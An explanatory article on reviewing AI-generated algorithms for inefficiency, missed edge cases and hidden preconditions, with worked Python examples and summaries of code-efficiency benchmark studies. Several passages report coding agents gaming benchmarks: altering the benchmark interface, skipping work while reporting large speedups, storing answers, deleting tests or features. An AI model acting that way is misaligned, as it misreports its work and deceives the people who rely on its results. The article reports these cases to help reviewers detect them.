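# How experts review AI-generated algorithms for inefficiency, missing edge cases and undocumented assumptions

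## What can reading an algorithm show that running its tests cannot?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an output, such as one for sorting names alphabetically or finding the shortest road between two towns. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write algorithms as working code within seconds. The person who asked for the code then has to decide whether to trust it.

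Programmers mostly check an algorithm in two ways. They run the code on a test suite, a fixed set of inputs, each with a check on the program's output. They also hold a code review, in which someone other than the author reads the code and judges whether it is right and whether the project should accept it. Google's engineers review essentially every change before it enters the company's code, and *Software Engineering at Google* (2020) explains that reviewers typically look at a change's tests, its design, and whether it works correctly and efficiently. An expert reviewer also knows the problem that the code solves, and may be a researcher in the field or a maintainer, someone who decides which changes enter a software project.

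Code can pass every test in its suite and still fail a review, as a nine-line Python example shows.

### A function that passes its test

The task is to merge overlapping intervals. An interval is a pair of numbers, a start and an end, like a room booking from 2 o'clock to 6. Given a list of bookings, the function should return the stretches of time when the room is busy, so that (1,3) and (2,6) become the single stretch (1,6). That sentence is a rough specification, a statement of what the program must do and for which inputs.

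```python
def merge(intervals):
    merged = [intervals[0]]
    for start, end in intervals[1:]:
        last_start, last_end = merged[-1]
        if start <= last_end:
            merged[-1] = (last_start, max(last_end, end))
        else:
            merged = merged + [(start, end)]
    return merged
```

The function stores the first interval in a new list called `merged`, then goes through the remaining intervals one at a time. If an interval starts at or before the end of the last stored one, the function extends the stored interval to whichever end is later. Otherwise it builds a new list by copying the old one and adding the interval. (Python counts list positions from 0, and position −1 means the last item.)

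Suppose the test suite contains one test, with the input (1,3), (2,6), (8,10). The function stores (1,3). The next interval starts at 2, inside (1,3), so the stored interval becomes (1,6). The last interval starts at 8, after 6, so the function adds it and correctly returns (1,6), (8,10). The test runs every line of the function, so line coverage, a common measure of how thorough a test suite is, is 100%.

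### What a reader finds

The first line of the body takes item 0 of the input. An empty list has no item 0, so the function crashes. An empty list is an edge case, an unusual but permitted input, and for a room with no bookings the function should return an empty list of busy times. Missing checks like this are common in generated code. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, analyzed 86,726 programs, written by seven language models, that had failed to compile or had crashed, and observed that the code often left out basic input checks. Because they studied only failures, their data don't show how often generated code in general omits these checks.

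Two intervals overlap when each starts no later than the other ends. The comparison `start <= last_end` checks only one of these two conditions. The other always holds if the intervals are sorted by start, but it can fail if they aren't. Given (5,6), (1,2), the function stores (5,6), finds that 1 is less than 6, and treats the two as overlapping. It then sets the end to the later of 6 and 2, which is still 6, and returns only (5,6). The booking from 1 to 2 is lost without an error message, so a calendar would show the room as free at that time and somebody could book it twice.

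The input must be sorted by start for this function to give a right answer. Such a requirement is called a precondition, and many good algorithms work only on sorted data. But no comment mentions this precondition and no line checks it, so it is an undocumented assumption.

The remaining fault is in the line that adds an interval, and to see it the reader has to know what `+` costs. According to the Python documentation's *Time complexity of operations on built-in types*, joining two lists takes time proportional to the sum of their lengths, because Python copies both into a new list. When all n intervals are disjoint, storing the second one copies one stored item, storing the third copies two, and storing the last copies n − 1. The total is

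1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2.

That is 45 copies for 10 intervals and about 5 billion for 100,000. In the test above, the function copies only one stored item. Programmers describe an algorithm's worst case by the most steps it can take on an input of size n, which they write here as O(n²). The notation keeps only the fastest-growing term and drops constant factors, so O(n²) means that an input ten times as large takes roughly a hundred times as many steps.

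A repaired version is no longer than the original, apart from its description:

```python
def merge(intervals):
    """Merge overlapping intervals, given in any order.

    Each interval is (start, end) with start <= end.
    Intervals that share an endpoint are merged.
    """
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1] = (merged[-1][0], max(merged[-1][1], end))
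        else:
            merged.append((start, end))
    return merged
```

If the list is empty, the loop never runs and the function returns an empty list. Sorting removes the dependence on input order. `append` adds an item to the existing list in time that, averaged over many additions, does not grow with the list. The sort is now the slowest step, at O(n log n), or about 1.7 million steps for 100,000 intervals. Keeping the sort and leaving it out are both defensible, as long as readers can see which was chosen. Someone whose bookings always arrive in order could reasonably leave it out to save time and state the precondition in the description.

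Reading can also establish that the repaired function is right for every list of proper intervals, including those that nobody tried. The argument uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that the stored intervals are in order, have gaps between them, and cover exactly the points covered by the intervals read so far. It holds before the first pass because nothing has been read or stored. When the function reads the next interval, (s, e), the sort ensures that s is no smaller than any earlier start. Every stored interval except the last ends before the last one begins, and therefore before s, so (s, e) can meet only the last one. If they meet, the function merges them into one unbroken interval. If they don't, it appends (s, e) after a gap. The invariant still holds in both cases, so after the final pass it is true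 of the function's output.

This is mathematical induction. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) called it the only pattern of reasoning he knew that could cope with loops. The same proof doesn't work for the original function, because one step is valid only if s is no smaller than the earlier starts. A reader who notices this has also found that the function fails on every list whose second interval starts before the first.

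### Why tests leave such gaps

A test suite covers only a sample of an algorithm's possible inputs. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years. A function that takes a list of intervals has even more, because the list can be any length.

Dijkstra used a hardware multiplier to illustrate the limits of testing. His university had acquired a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, and he asked how anyone could know that it worked. Testing all 2^54 pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. He argued that a tester who treats the multiplier as a black box can only sample the pairs, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Avoiding this requires looking inside the multiplier and reasoning from its structure. He concluded that program testing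 serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". At a billion tests a second, checking every pair would now take about seven months, but each extra bit in both factors quadruples the work, so testing a 32-bit multiplier at that speed would still take centuries.

The remark is too strong if taken literally. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that trying every input can prove a function correct if the set of inputs is finite, and that a passing test rules out a fault on the input it tried. Goodenough and Gerhart proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Their theorem is useful in practice only if someone can show that the test is reliable, which usually requires knowing how the program works.

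Reading the merging function shows that it only compares endpoints and never does arithmetic on them, so its behavior depends only on their order. Three intervals have six endpoints, and the whole numbers from 1 to 6 are enough to produce every possible order among them. Testing all 9,261 lists of three intervals with endpoints in that range therefore shows whether the function is correct for every list of exactly three intervals, however large the numbers. Someone who ran the same tests without reading the code would not know that the results apply beyond the numbers tested.

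Tests are also usually small, because people write them by hand and want them to finish quickly. *Lists*, from the online textbook publisher Runestone Academy, reports that building a list of 1,000 numbers took 6.54 milliseconds with the slow pattern, which uses `+`, and 0.31 milliseconds with `append`. Although `+` took 21 times as long, nobody watching a test run would notice either delay. If the time grew in proportion to the amount of copying, 100,000 numbers would take over a minute with `+` and about 0.03 seconds with `append`.

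Whoever writes the tests can also repeat an assumption made in the code. A programmer who pictures intervals laid out along a timeline will write the function for sorted input and then test it with sorted examples. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured a similar pattern in language models. The study used faulty programs that five models had written for standard programming tasks, excluding those whose faults were easy to expose. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation, directly after the faulty code, and about 25% when it started afresh from the task description alone. Neither the number of tests nor line coverage, which was above 95% for every model in both conditions, explained the gap. The researchers suspect that it comes from the expected answers written into the tests.

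*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example of a test with a wrong expected answer. A method in a widely used Java library should report that two pieces of text are equal if they contain the same characters, even when the program stores them as different types of object. The faulty version reported that "abc" in one type and "abc" in another were unequal, and a model given that code wrote a test requiring them to be unequal. Such a test passes on the faulty code and fails once somebody repairs it. Zhao and colleagues ran 11 models on 318 methods with real faults. The models wrote more tests of this kind, and fewer that exposed the fault, when given the faulty code than when given the corrected code. For the merging function, an equivalent test would list (5,6) as the right answer for (5,6), (1,2).

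Konstantinou and colleagues used GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, among others, and Zhao and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. The models in both experiments are well behind the strongest of late 2026, so the percentages will have changed. But the mechanism does not depend on weak models, and it also affects human reviewers. A reviewer who also pictures the intervals on a timeline can overlook the missing sort.

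### What running the code adds

In March 1977 the computer scientist Donald Knuth sent a colleague a memo about a data structure. He recounts in *Frequently Asked Questions* that the memo ended with a warning to beware of bugs in the code, because "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." Both a written proof and a reading of the code can contain mistakes. Running the program takes little effort and can reveal them without depending on the reader's attention.

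Timing code also corrects wrong beliefs about how fast built-in operations are. The Runestone textbook lists `+` as O(k), where k is the size of the list "being concatenated". A reader who took that to mean the one-item list on the right would conclude that the slow line in the merging function runs as fast as `append`. The textbook's own timings rule that out, and the Python documentation gives the running time as proportional to the sum of both lengths. Other processes on the same computer disturb timings, which is why the textbook repeats each run a thousand times, and timing a single input size reveals little about how the running time grows. But O notation drops the constant factors, so only a measurement on realistic data shows how many seconds a user will wait.

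A reviewer who reads only the program cannot see a fault in the language, a library or the processor, whereas a test that happens to trigger the fault will fail. Dijkstra admitted that he had helped to create one such fault. When he and his colleagues implemented the language ALGOL 60, they made `x = y` true even when two numbers differed slightly in their last digit, to help programmers whose calculations came close to an answer without reaching it exactly. As a result, a = b and b = c no longer guaranteed a = c, and a program that relied on that guarantee could go wrong even though every line of it was right. They soon reversed the decision.

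It is sensible to both run the tests and read the code, and the order matters a little. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, advises reviewers of AI-generated code to run the automated tests first and read afterwards. That saves an expert from spending an hour on code that does not compile.

### Code without an author to ask

Nothing in the merging function marks it as machine-written, and people have long made the same three mistakes when merging intervals. But the reviewer of AI-generated code is in a different situation from the reviewer of code written by a person.

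Generated code tends to have sensible names and a neat layout even where the logic is wrong, so reviewers get less help from untidiness, which they have often taken as a hint that the author was in a hurry. In its guide, GitHub advises reviewers to be skeptical of code that "looks right" but does not match the intent, and to watch for tests that an AI tool has deleted or skipped instead of fixing the code. A test suite may therefore pass because the tests that would have failed no longer run.

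There is also far more AI-generated code to review. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, describes how the maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request (a proposed change submitted for review). The code may have been fine, but nobody had time to read it, and reviewing generated code was, in the words Osmani cites, "more taxing" than reviewing a person's.

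The harder problem is that generated code has no author to ask about its choices. The `<=` in the merging function combines (1,3) and (3,5) into one interval, (1,5). This is harmless in a display of busy times, but a program that sends one bill per stretch of use would send one bill instead of two. A reviewer cannot tell from the code alone which behavior its users need, and would ordinarily ask the author. Google describes questions about why a change takes the form it does as part of the review process. The person who submitted generated code, however, may never have considered the matter. A language model will produce an explanation on request, but that explanation is new text written after the fact, and the reviewer has to check it like any other output.

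LLVM, a large open-source project that makes compilers and related tools, lets contributors use any AI tools they like, but its policy requires a human author to read and review all generated code before asking anyone else to. The author should also be able to answer questions about the code during review. The policy's stated reason is that AI tools shift effort from the person who writes the code to the person who reviews it. Under this policy, a contributor who has no view on whether (1,3) and (3,5) should merge is not yet ready to send the function to a maintainer.

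## How does a reviewer find that an algorithm is too slow?

A slow algorithm returns the same answers as a fast one, so a test that checks only the answers passes for both. Reviewers find the difference by estimating the running time from the code and then timing the program to check the estimate.

### Counting steps in the code

This Python function counts how often each word occurs in a list:

```python
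def count_words(words):
    counts = {}
    for word in words:
        counts[word] = words.count(word)
    return counts
```

The reviewer starts by naming the quantity that can grow, which here is the number of words, n. Word length varies too, but it doesn't grow with the document. Many programs have more than one such quantity. The total time spent searching a table, for instance, depends on both the number of rows and the number of searches, and a reviewer who considers only one can miss the slow case.

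The reviewer next counts the passes through each loop. This function has a single loop, which runs n times. If that loop contained a second loop that also ran n times on every pass, the total would be n × n = n². Some nested loops take fewer steps. A function that combines two sorted lists, for example, may contain an inner loop that moves a marker along the second list. If the marker never moves back, the inner loop takes at most n steps over the whole run. A loop that halves the remaining range on every pass runs about log₂ n times, which is about 20 times for a million items.

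Library calls and copies then add work that is not visible in the loops. The single call `words.count(word)` compares the word with every item in the list. With n passes and n comparisons in each, the function makes n² comparisons, or 10 billion for 100,000 words. The `+` in the interval function likewise made copies that were easy to miss. Other short Python expressions can take just as many steps: `x in items` may read a whole list, `items[1:]` copies everything after the first item, and `items.pop(0)` moves every remaining item forward one place. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a repeated `count` in the baseline solution to a task in EvalPerf, a benchmark for efficient code.

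Some algorithms stop as soon as they find what they want, so their cost depends on the contents of the input as well as its size. The reviewer therefore has to construct the worst input. Another baseline solution that Le and colleagues examined reports whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. It uses three nested loops to try every triple and stops at the first success. Given 1, 2, −3 followed by a million other numbers, it finishes after one attempt. The worst input is a list with no such triple, and a list of positive numbers is an easy example. The loops then try all

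n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6

triples, about 166 million for a list of 1,000.

Finally, the reviewer compares this running time with that of the best method known for the problem, the step where knowledge of the subject matters most. Nothing in the three loops looks wrong, but someone who has met the problem before (researchers call it 3SUM) knows a quadratic solution. For each number x, it starts with an empty set and goes through the numbers after x. If a number y is already in the set, a triple exists. Otherwise, it adds −x − y, the value that would complete a triple with x and y. Python can check whether a set contains a value in constant time on average, so 1,000 numbers need about 500,000 checks instead of 166 million attempts. That average depends on an assumption about the input, since somebody who chooses the numbers maliciously can make the lookups slow.

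Any word counter has to read every word at least once, so its running time can't grow more slowly than n. Replacing the slow line with `counts[word] = counts.get(word, 0) + 1`, which keeps a running tally, makes the running time grow in proportion to n.

### Doubling the input

A reviewer can check such an estimate without knowing how fast the computer is. Suppose that for large inputs the running time T(n) is roughly a·nᵇ, where a depends on the machine and b on the algorithm. Doubling the input gives

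T(2n)/T(n) = a(2n)ᵇ/(a·nᵇ) = 2ᵇ.

The machine's speed cancels out, and the ratio reveals the exponent.

| Growth in cost | Ratio of times when n doubles |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| log n | About 1.1 at n = 1,000 |
| n | 2 |
| n log n | About 2.2 at n = 1,000 |
| n² | 4 |
| n³ | 8 |

A ratio near 2 suggests linear running time, and a ratio near 4 suggests quadratic. The word counter should give about 4 before the repair and about 2 after it. A reviewer usually can't tell n from n log n this way, because the difference is about as small as the timing errors.

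Those errors can be large. In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) submitted each program five times to LeetCode, a website of programming exercises that reports running times. For a typical program, the longest time was 1.26 times the shortest, and in the worst case it was 8.5 times. With errors of the typical size, a true ratio of 2 could appear as anything from 1.6 to 2.5. On a computer that ran nothing else, repeated timings typically varied by only 1% to 3%. Le and colleagues cite a common recommendation to run each version at least 30 times. It also helps to start with an input large enough that the program runs for about a second, and to double its size several times.

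Even accurate timings cover only the inputs that somebody tried. Random lists of small positive and negative numbers almost always contain a triple that sums to zero near the start, so the cubic function would seem to take constant time on them. Doubling the input size is informative only if the reviewer has worked out what the worst input looks like.

The test sizes may also be too small to reveal quadratic growth. If an algorithm needs 1,000n + n² steps, going from 100 items to 200 multiplies the steps by 2.2, which looks linear. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 multiplies them by 3.98, close to the fourfold increase of a quadratic algorithm. A program can therefore appear linear at every size a developer tests but show quadratic growth on a customer's larger data.

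A program that stores its earlier answers can spoil the experiment too. To time very fast functions, Rua and colleagues called them repeatedly on the same input. They scanned 8,720 correct solutions and found 31 that kept results between calls. When they reran 30 of these and made each call start without stored results, the typical solution took 30 times as long. Giving the program new data for every run usually avoids the problem.

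The most serious gap is that the ratio cancels the constant a along with the effect of the machine's speed. A program that does a thousand times more work than necessary on every item still has a ratio of 2. Only a comparison with another program reveals that kind of waste.

### A database that scanned every row

SQLite is a small database, written in the language C, that runs inside most phones and web browsers. In March 2026 a post on the KatanaQuant blog, *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code.*, examined a version that AI had rewritten in Rust. The 576,000-line rewrite compiled and passed its tests. The author timed 100 lookups by primary key, the column that identifies each row, in a table of 100 rows. SQLite took 0.09 milliseconds and the rewrite took 1,815.43, or 20,171 times as long.

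SQLite stores the rows of a table in a B-tree, sorted by an internal row number. The tree consists of pages, which are blocks of a few kilobytes each. The top page holds a sorted list of row numbers that divide the table into ranges, and a pointer to a lower page for each range. To find row 5, SQLite finds the range that contains 5, follows its pointer and repeats the search on the next page until it reaches the page that holds the row. Since every page is sorted, each comparison can rule out about half of the remaining rows. A lookup in a table of n rows therefore takes about log₂ n comparisons, which is 7 for 100 rows and 20 for a million.

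The rewrite contained such a search but hardly ever used it. A database's query planner determines how to find the rows a user asks for. When a table has a column declared as `id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY`, SQLite treats `id` as another name for the row number, so it can find `id = 5` by searching the tree. The rewrite's planner used the tree search only if the request contained one of the three built-in names for the row number: `rowid`, `_rowid_` or `oid`. For any other name, including `id`, the rewrite read the whole table row by row. It still returned the right row, so tests of its answers passed.

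A reviewer who applied the counting method to the planner would find the fault quickly. With n rows and m lookups, the scan makes up to mn comparisons and the tree search about m·log₂ n. The author puts this at 10,000 comparisons against roughly 700, which is right for 100 rows and 100 lookups but accounts for a slowdown of only about 14 times. If the scan had been the only fault, the rewrite would have taken about 1.3 milliseconds instead of 1,815, so a further factor of roughly 1,400 must have other causes.

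The time per comparison leads to the same conclusion. If the scan accounted for all 1,815 milliseconds, each of its 10,000 comparisons would take 0.18 milliseconds, or about half a million cycles of a 3-gigahertz processor, but comparing two whole numbers takes only a few cycles. The post describes other work that takes time, including copying the parsed query for every request and allocating a new block of memory for every page read.

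The scan matters more as the table grows. With a million rows, a lookup takes up to a million comparisons instead of 20, while the overhead for each request stays about the same. An engineer who removed the extra copying and retested on 100 rows might well think the problem was fixed.

Doubling the table from 100 rows to 200 could have misled the author. If fixed overhead takes up nearly all the time, the two running times are almost equal, as they should be with a good index. From the comparison with SQLite, the author could tell both that something was wrong and which code to read. Reading all 576,000 lines at 500 lines an hour would take about 29 working weeks, but a reader who knows databases can go from a slow primary-key lookup to the few functions that choose between a search and a scan.

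### When the slow algorithm is good enough

On its own, scanning 100 rows is reasonable, because nobody notices a delay of 1.3 milliseconds. For small inputs, a simple algorithm with a poor worst case is often the better choice, because a sophisticated one has to do extra work first, such as building a set or a tree. For a list of six numbers, the cubic 3SUM method tries at most 20 triples, while the quadratic one makes up to 14 checks, each of which takes longer than an addition. Le and colleagues make a similar point about lists of four items, where both kinds of algorithm finish within microseconds.

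The crossover is easy to estimate. If one method takes n² steps of 1 nanosecond and another takes n·log₂ n steps of 20 nanoseconds, the quadratic method is faster up to about 140 items. Python's built-in sort uses this effect by sorting short stretches of a list with insertion sort, which is quadratic, before merging them with a method that scales better. Shorter code is also easier to check and leaves fewer places for mistakes.

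This defense depends on n staying small, so the reviewer has to ask who controls it. A list of public holidays will not reach 10,000 entries, but a list of customers might. A general-purpose database has no such limit, since its users decide how large the tables are. The number of calls also matters. A function that wastes a millisecond is harmless in a monthly report but a serious problem in a service that runs it 10,000 times a second. If the slow version stays, its description should give the input size it was meant for, so that anyone who later uses it on a larger input knows it will be slow.

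### A regex engine that won the wrong race

A benchmark exposed slow code in the SQLite case, but benchmarks can also make slow code look fast, particularly when an AI agent has been working to improve the benchmark score. *The benchmarkpocalypse* (Luu, 2026) describes an experiment with a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns such as "one or more digits followed by a comma". Luu had an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol build one in a loop for a month, with instructions not to overfit to the benchmark but little supervision.

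The benchmark was rebar, a broad collection of regex tests. After about two weeks, the engine roughly matched Rust's standard regex library, which Luu calls the fastest general-purpose engine. After about two more weeks, it was apparently 1.4 times as fast. Luu then ran it on a held-out benchmark from the text-search tool ripgrep, so the agent could not have tuned the code to it. The engine was 10 times slower than the Rust library on this benchmark, and in some cases its running time grew so steeply that Luu gave up waiting.

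Luu next told the agent that a held-out benchmark existed and would decide its score. This worked better than asking it not to cheat. The engine improved but was still 2.4 times slower than the Rust library on the held-out tests overall, and 4 times slower on those that seemed to matter in practice.

Just before publishing, Luu spent about a minute checking the results and found that the original lead had not been real even on rebar. The agent had changed the interface through which the benchmark called the engine, which allowed shortcuts that rebar's rules did not. With the proper interface restored, the engine was 1.5 times slower than the Rust library on rebar. A few more hours of automated work produced a reported lead of 1.28 times. In another minute of checking, Luu found that in one search, for a pattern that matches the whole text, the engine returned the number of matches without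 reading the text. It had also searched many lines together in a test that was supposed to go line by line. With these shortcuts removed, the engine was 1.4 times slower. After one more night, the agent reported that it was 1.5 times faster, and Luu stopped there.

Luu warns that all these figures are more likely than usual to be wrong. Luu planned to write the post in half an hour, and a quick look at two benchmarks had revealed a fault in each, so others probably remained. The new engine also used special processor instructions, which may have made the comparison unfair to the Rust library. The exact ratios therefore deserve little confidence. The reversals are more trustworthy because each followed from a specific fault that Luu could point to in the code or in how the test ran.

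Other groups have seen the same behavior under more controlled conditions. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave seven combinations of model and agent software 12 programs that worked but were deliberately inefficient. Some of the first speedups were far larger than any the researchers could later verify. When they read the agents' work, they found that one agent had studied how the benchmark ran the program, then rewritten the program to suit those conditions. Rua and colleagues routinely inspect any correct solution that runs at least twice as fast as the median for its task. One task required building large trees and computing a checksum from each. Four solutions computed the checksums from a formula without building any trees, which made them 22 to 262 times faster than the fastest solution that built the trees. Reviewers should therefore investigate unexpectedly fast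 results as well as slow ones.

However, it is not always clear that an agent has done anything wrong. Engineers often tune a program to the data it will process, and Cui and colleagues accept that this can be sound practice when the workload is fixed. Luu found that the new engine was faster for some uses and thinks that specialized engines may now be worth building, since an agent can do for little money what used to take a rare expert. The dispute is over how people describe the result. Tuning a program for one company's logs can be good engineering, but it would be misleading to present that program as the world's fastest regex engine. As a test, Cui and colleagues propose replacing the data with equivalent data and checking whether the speedup remains.

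### How generated code compares with expert code

To measure how often models write slow code, researchers have built benchmarks that compare generated programs with expert solutions to the same tasks. Early results favored the human solutions. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (Chen et al., 2025) cites a result from EffiBench, a set of LeetCode exercises, in which GPT-4's code took on average 3.12 times as long to run as the human solutions. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, reports that models also "consistently underperform human experts in efficiency" on EffiBench-X, a successor covering six programming languages. The gap was wider in Java, C++ and Go than in Python, Ruby and JavaScript.

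Le and colleagues give reasons to be careful with these comparisons. They took 1,538 tasks from four benchmarks (EffiBench, ENAMEL, EvalPerf and Mercury), each with a baseline solution and a supposedly faster one, and ran both solutions 30 times. The second solution was measurably faster in only 6.11% of the tasks. The researchers then read 308 of the remaining pairs. They found no meaningful improvement in 99, including 15 where the two programs were identical. The other 209 did contain a better algorithm or data structure, but the test inputs were too small for it to matter. The overall figure is low partly because 1,000 of the tasks came from EffiBench, where GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model, wrote the "fast" solutions. But even in EvalPerf, where people had optimized the solutions, only 13.56% were measurably faster. Small differences on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence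 of anyone's skill, though a threefold average gap like GPT-4's is hard to dismiss as noise.

In November 2026, Rua and colleagues tested 13 much newer models on 99 LeetCode problems and 10 heavier computing tasks, in seven programming languages. The LeetCode problems were chosen because good and bad solutions to them differ clearly in speed. GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 99.7% of the LeetCode tasks and all of the heavier ones. Correct code from the other models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, took 1.1 to 1.6 times as long to run as GPT-6 Astra's on the LeetCode problems and 1.2 to 3.6 times as long on the heavier tasks. More expensive code was not reliably faster. A correct LeetCode solution from Claude Fable 5.1 cost 2.6 times as much as one from GPT-6 Astra and ran more slowly on average.

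The study cannot show whether the newest models match experts, because it includes no human solutions. The researchers found no set that fitted all their problems. The newest models' first attempts do leave room for improvement. On average, GPT-6 Astra's LeetCode solutions took 1.73 times as long as the fastest correct solution any of the 13 models produced for the same task. Each model had one attempt and could not time its code and revise it, although an agent at work normally can.

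Larger benchmarks do allow this. They give an agent a real software project and ask it to make a particular job run faster, then compare the result with a change that an expert made to the same project. One is GSO, which has 102 tasks. An attempt succeeds if the program still works correctly and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speedup. The benchmark's creators reported in 2025 that the best model succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tasks. By the end of April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 41.18%, according to Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*

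A few of the successes on GSO are not real. The instructions, reproduced in Epoch AI's *GSO*, ask for general improvements and warn against optimizing for the example's inputs, but the GSO developers' *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that models store answers, tailor code to the tests and delete features. The 95% threshold filters out most of these attempts because it is hard to reach with crude tricks, but 1% to 5% still get through. The GSO leaderboard now offers a second score that penalizes detected tricks.

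*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, with 498 tasks from nine widely used Python projects. It scores an agent by dividing the agent's speedup by the expert's. If the expert made a job 5 times as fast and the agent made it 1.2 times as fast, the agent scores 1.2/5 = 0.24 on that task. The best overall score in the original experiments was 0.225, for Claude Opus 4.5. In June 2026, the highest score on LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page was 0.348, for MiniMax M3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights.

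A few very low task scores can dominate an agent's overall score, so the overall scores do not mean that agents achieve about a quarter or a third of what experts do. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/r, where r is the agent's score on each task. The formula raises any r below 0.001 to 0.001, so a single task can add as much as 1,000 to the sum. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and hit this floor on one would score 498/(497 + 1,000), or about 0.33. This can happen when the expert made a job a thousand times faster and the agent's change broke a test, because the benchmark then treats the agent as having achieved no speedup.

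Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.155 overall, even though its median task score was 1.006 and it beat the expert on 258 of the 498 tasks. For the eight systems they compared, the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in the score. The best agents of early 2026 were therefore about level with the expert on a typical task but occasionally fell very far short. MiniMax M3 may have scored higher because it avoided a few very poor results rather than because its code was faster throughout.

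The expert solutions don't always reproduce their speedups either. Chen and colleagues reran them three times on each of four types of cloud computer. In SWE-fficiency, 411 of the 498 solutions met the benchmark's own standard for a real improvement in every run, but in GSO only 39 of the 102 did. On the 450 tasks that passed this check, at least one of ten AI systems matched or beat the expert on 384, or 85.3%. No single system did that well, but few of these optimizations were out of reach for all ten, and the strongest models of late 2026 have since overtaken the models tested.

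When agents fall short, it is often because they work on the wrong part of the program. Ma and colleagues found that more than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the agents never edited. The agents tended to add caches and fast paths for special cases, and to stop at the first measurable gain, while the experts reduced the work that the code did on every item. Some of the agents' changes were faults that a reviewer would have to catch. For example, one agent sped up an operation on grouped data by returning the data unchanged. The study used models from 2025, and these habits may have weakened since.

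These benchmarks also specify which operation is slow, so the agent doesn't have to do that part of the reviewer's job. Chen and colleagues point out that in real projects engineers usually have to start with measurements of a whole system and decide which of its many operations is worth improving. In the SQLite rewrite, somebody had to think of timing a lookup by primary key before anyone had a reason to read the planner.

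## How does a reviewer find inputs that the algorithm does not handle?

A missing case stays hidden until somebody thinks of an input that triggers it. Nobody can think of every input, so reviewers group the permitted inputs into classes, where the algorithm should treat all inputs in a class the same way, and then check the inputs at the edges of each class.

### Dividing up the inputs

A function might search a sorted list for a target and return the target's position, or −1 if the list does not contain it. The target may be smaller than every item, larger than every item, equal to one of them, or in a gap between two neighbors. A reviewer who has seen the function correctly report that 4 is missing from (1, 3, 5, 7) learns little by also trying 6. Both numbers fall in a gap and the same lines of code handle them, so the function will very probably be right about 6 too.

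The edges deserve more attention. A programmer who writes `<` instead of `<=` changes the result only when the two sides are equal, so examples from the middle of a class still pass. For the search, the edges include a target equal to the first or last item, a list with one item, and a list with none. Some boundaries come up so often that they make a useful checklist:

| Input | Boundaries to try |
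|---|---|
| List | Empty, one item, two items, all items equal, largest permitted length |
| Whole number | Zero, one, a negative number, smallest and largest permitted values |
| Text | Empty, one character, only spaces, accented letters |
| Graph (points joined by links) | No points, one point, a point with no links, two separate parts |

A reviewer can find more classes of input in the code, because every `if` and loop condition splits the inputs in two. But the code has no `if` for a case the programmer forgot, so the reviewer must also draw classes from the specification and knowledge of the subject. For example, someone who works with maps knows that longitude jumps from 180 to −180 in the middle of the Pacific, which a general checklist is unlikely to mention.

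An expert adds most through that kind of knowledge, because coding agents already test the standard values more thoroughly than people do. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a study of tests in open-source projects, found that 27.7% of agents' tests covered an input of zero, compared with 11.2% of people's. The study suggests that agents list such values almost mechanically, while people skip those they consider unlikely.

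### A search that misses the last candidate

This version of the search repeatedly halves the part of the list that could still contain the target:

```python
def find(items, target):
    low, high = 0, len(items) - 1
    while low < high:
        mid = (low + high) // 2
        if items[mid] == target:
            return mid
        if items[mid] < target:
            low = mid + 1
        else:
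            high = mid - 1
    return -1
```

Suppose the tests use the list (10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70) and search for 40, 20, 60 and 35. The function finds the first three and correctly reports that 35 is missing. Together, the four tests run every line.

The reviewer next tests a boundary case, a one-item list, by searching for 10 in (10). Both `low` and `high` start at 0. The loop runs only while `low` is less than `high`, so it never starts, and the function returns −1 for an item that is there. The fault also affects longer lists, because the loop stops whenever the search narrows to a single candidate, without checking it. In the seven-item list, the function fails to find four items (10, 30, 50 and 70).

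A loop invariant leads to the same fault without any lucky choice of input. Here the invariant is that if the target is in the list at all, it lies somewhere from position `low` to position `high`. The reviewer checks it in three places:

- At the start, the range covers the whole list, so the invariant holds.
- In each step, if the middle item is smaller than the target, then so is everything before it, because the list is sorted. The function can safely discard that half. The same reasoning applies in the other direction.
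- At the exit, the function returns −1, which is justified only if no candidates remain. The loop can stop with `low` equal to `high`, when one candidate does remain.

The argument fails at the loop's exit, and the point of failure is exactly the missing case. Changing the condition to `low <= high` handles that case. The reviewer should then confirm that the repaired loop always ends. It does, because every pass that does not return removes at least the middle item from the range. If the code had used `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1`, a search for 5 in (10) would run forever under the new condition.

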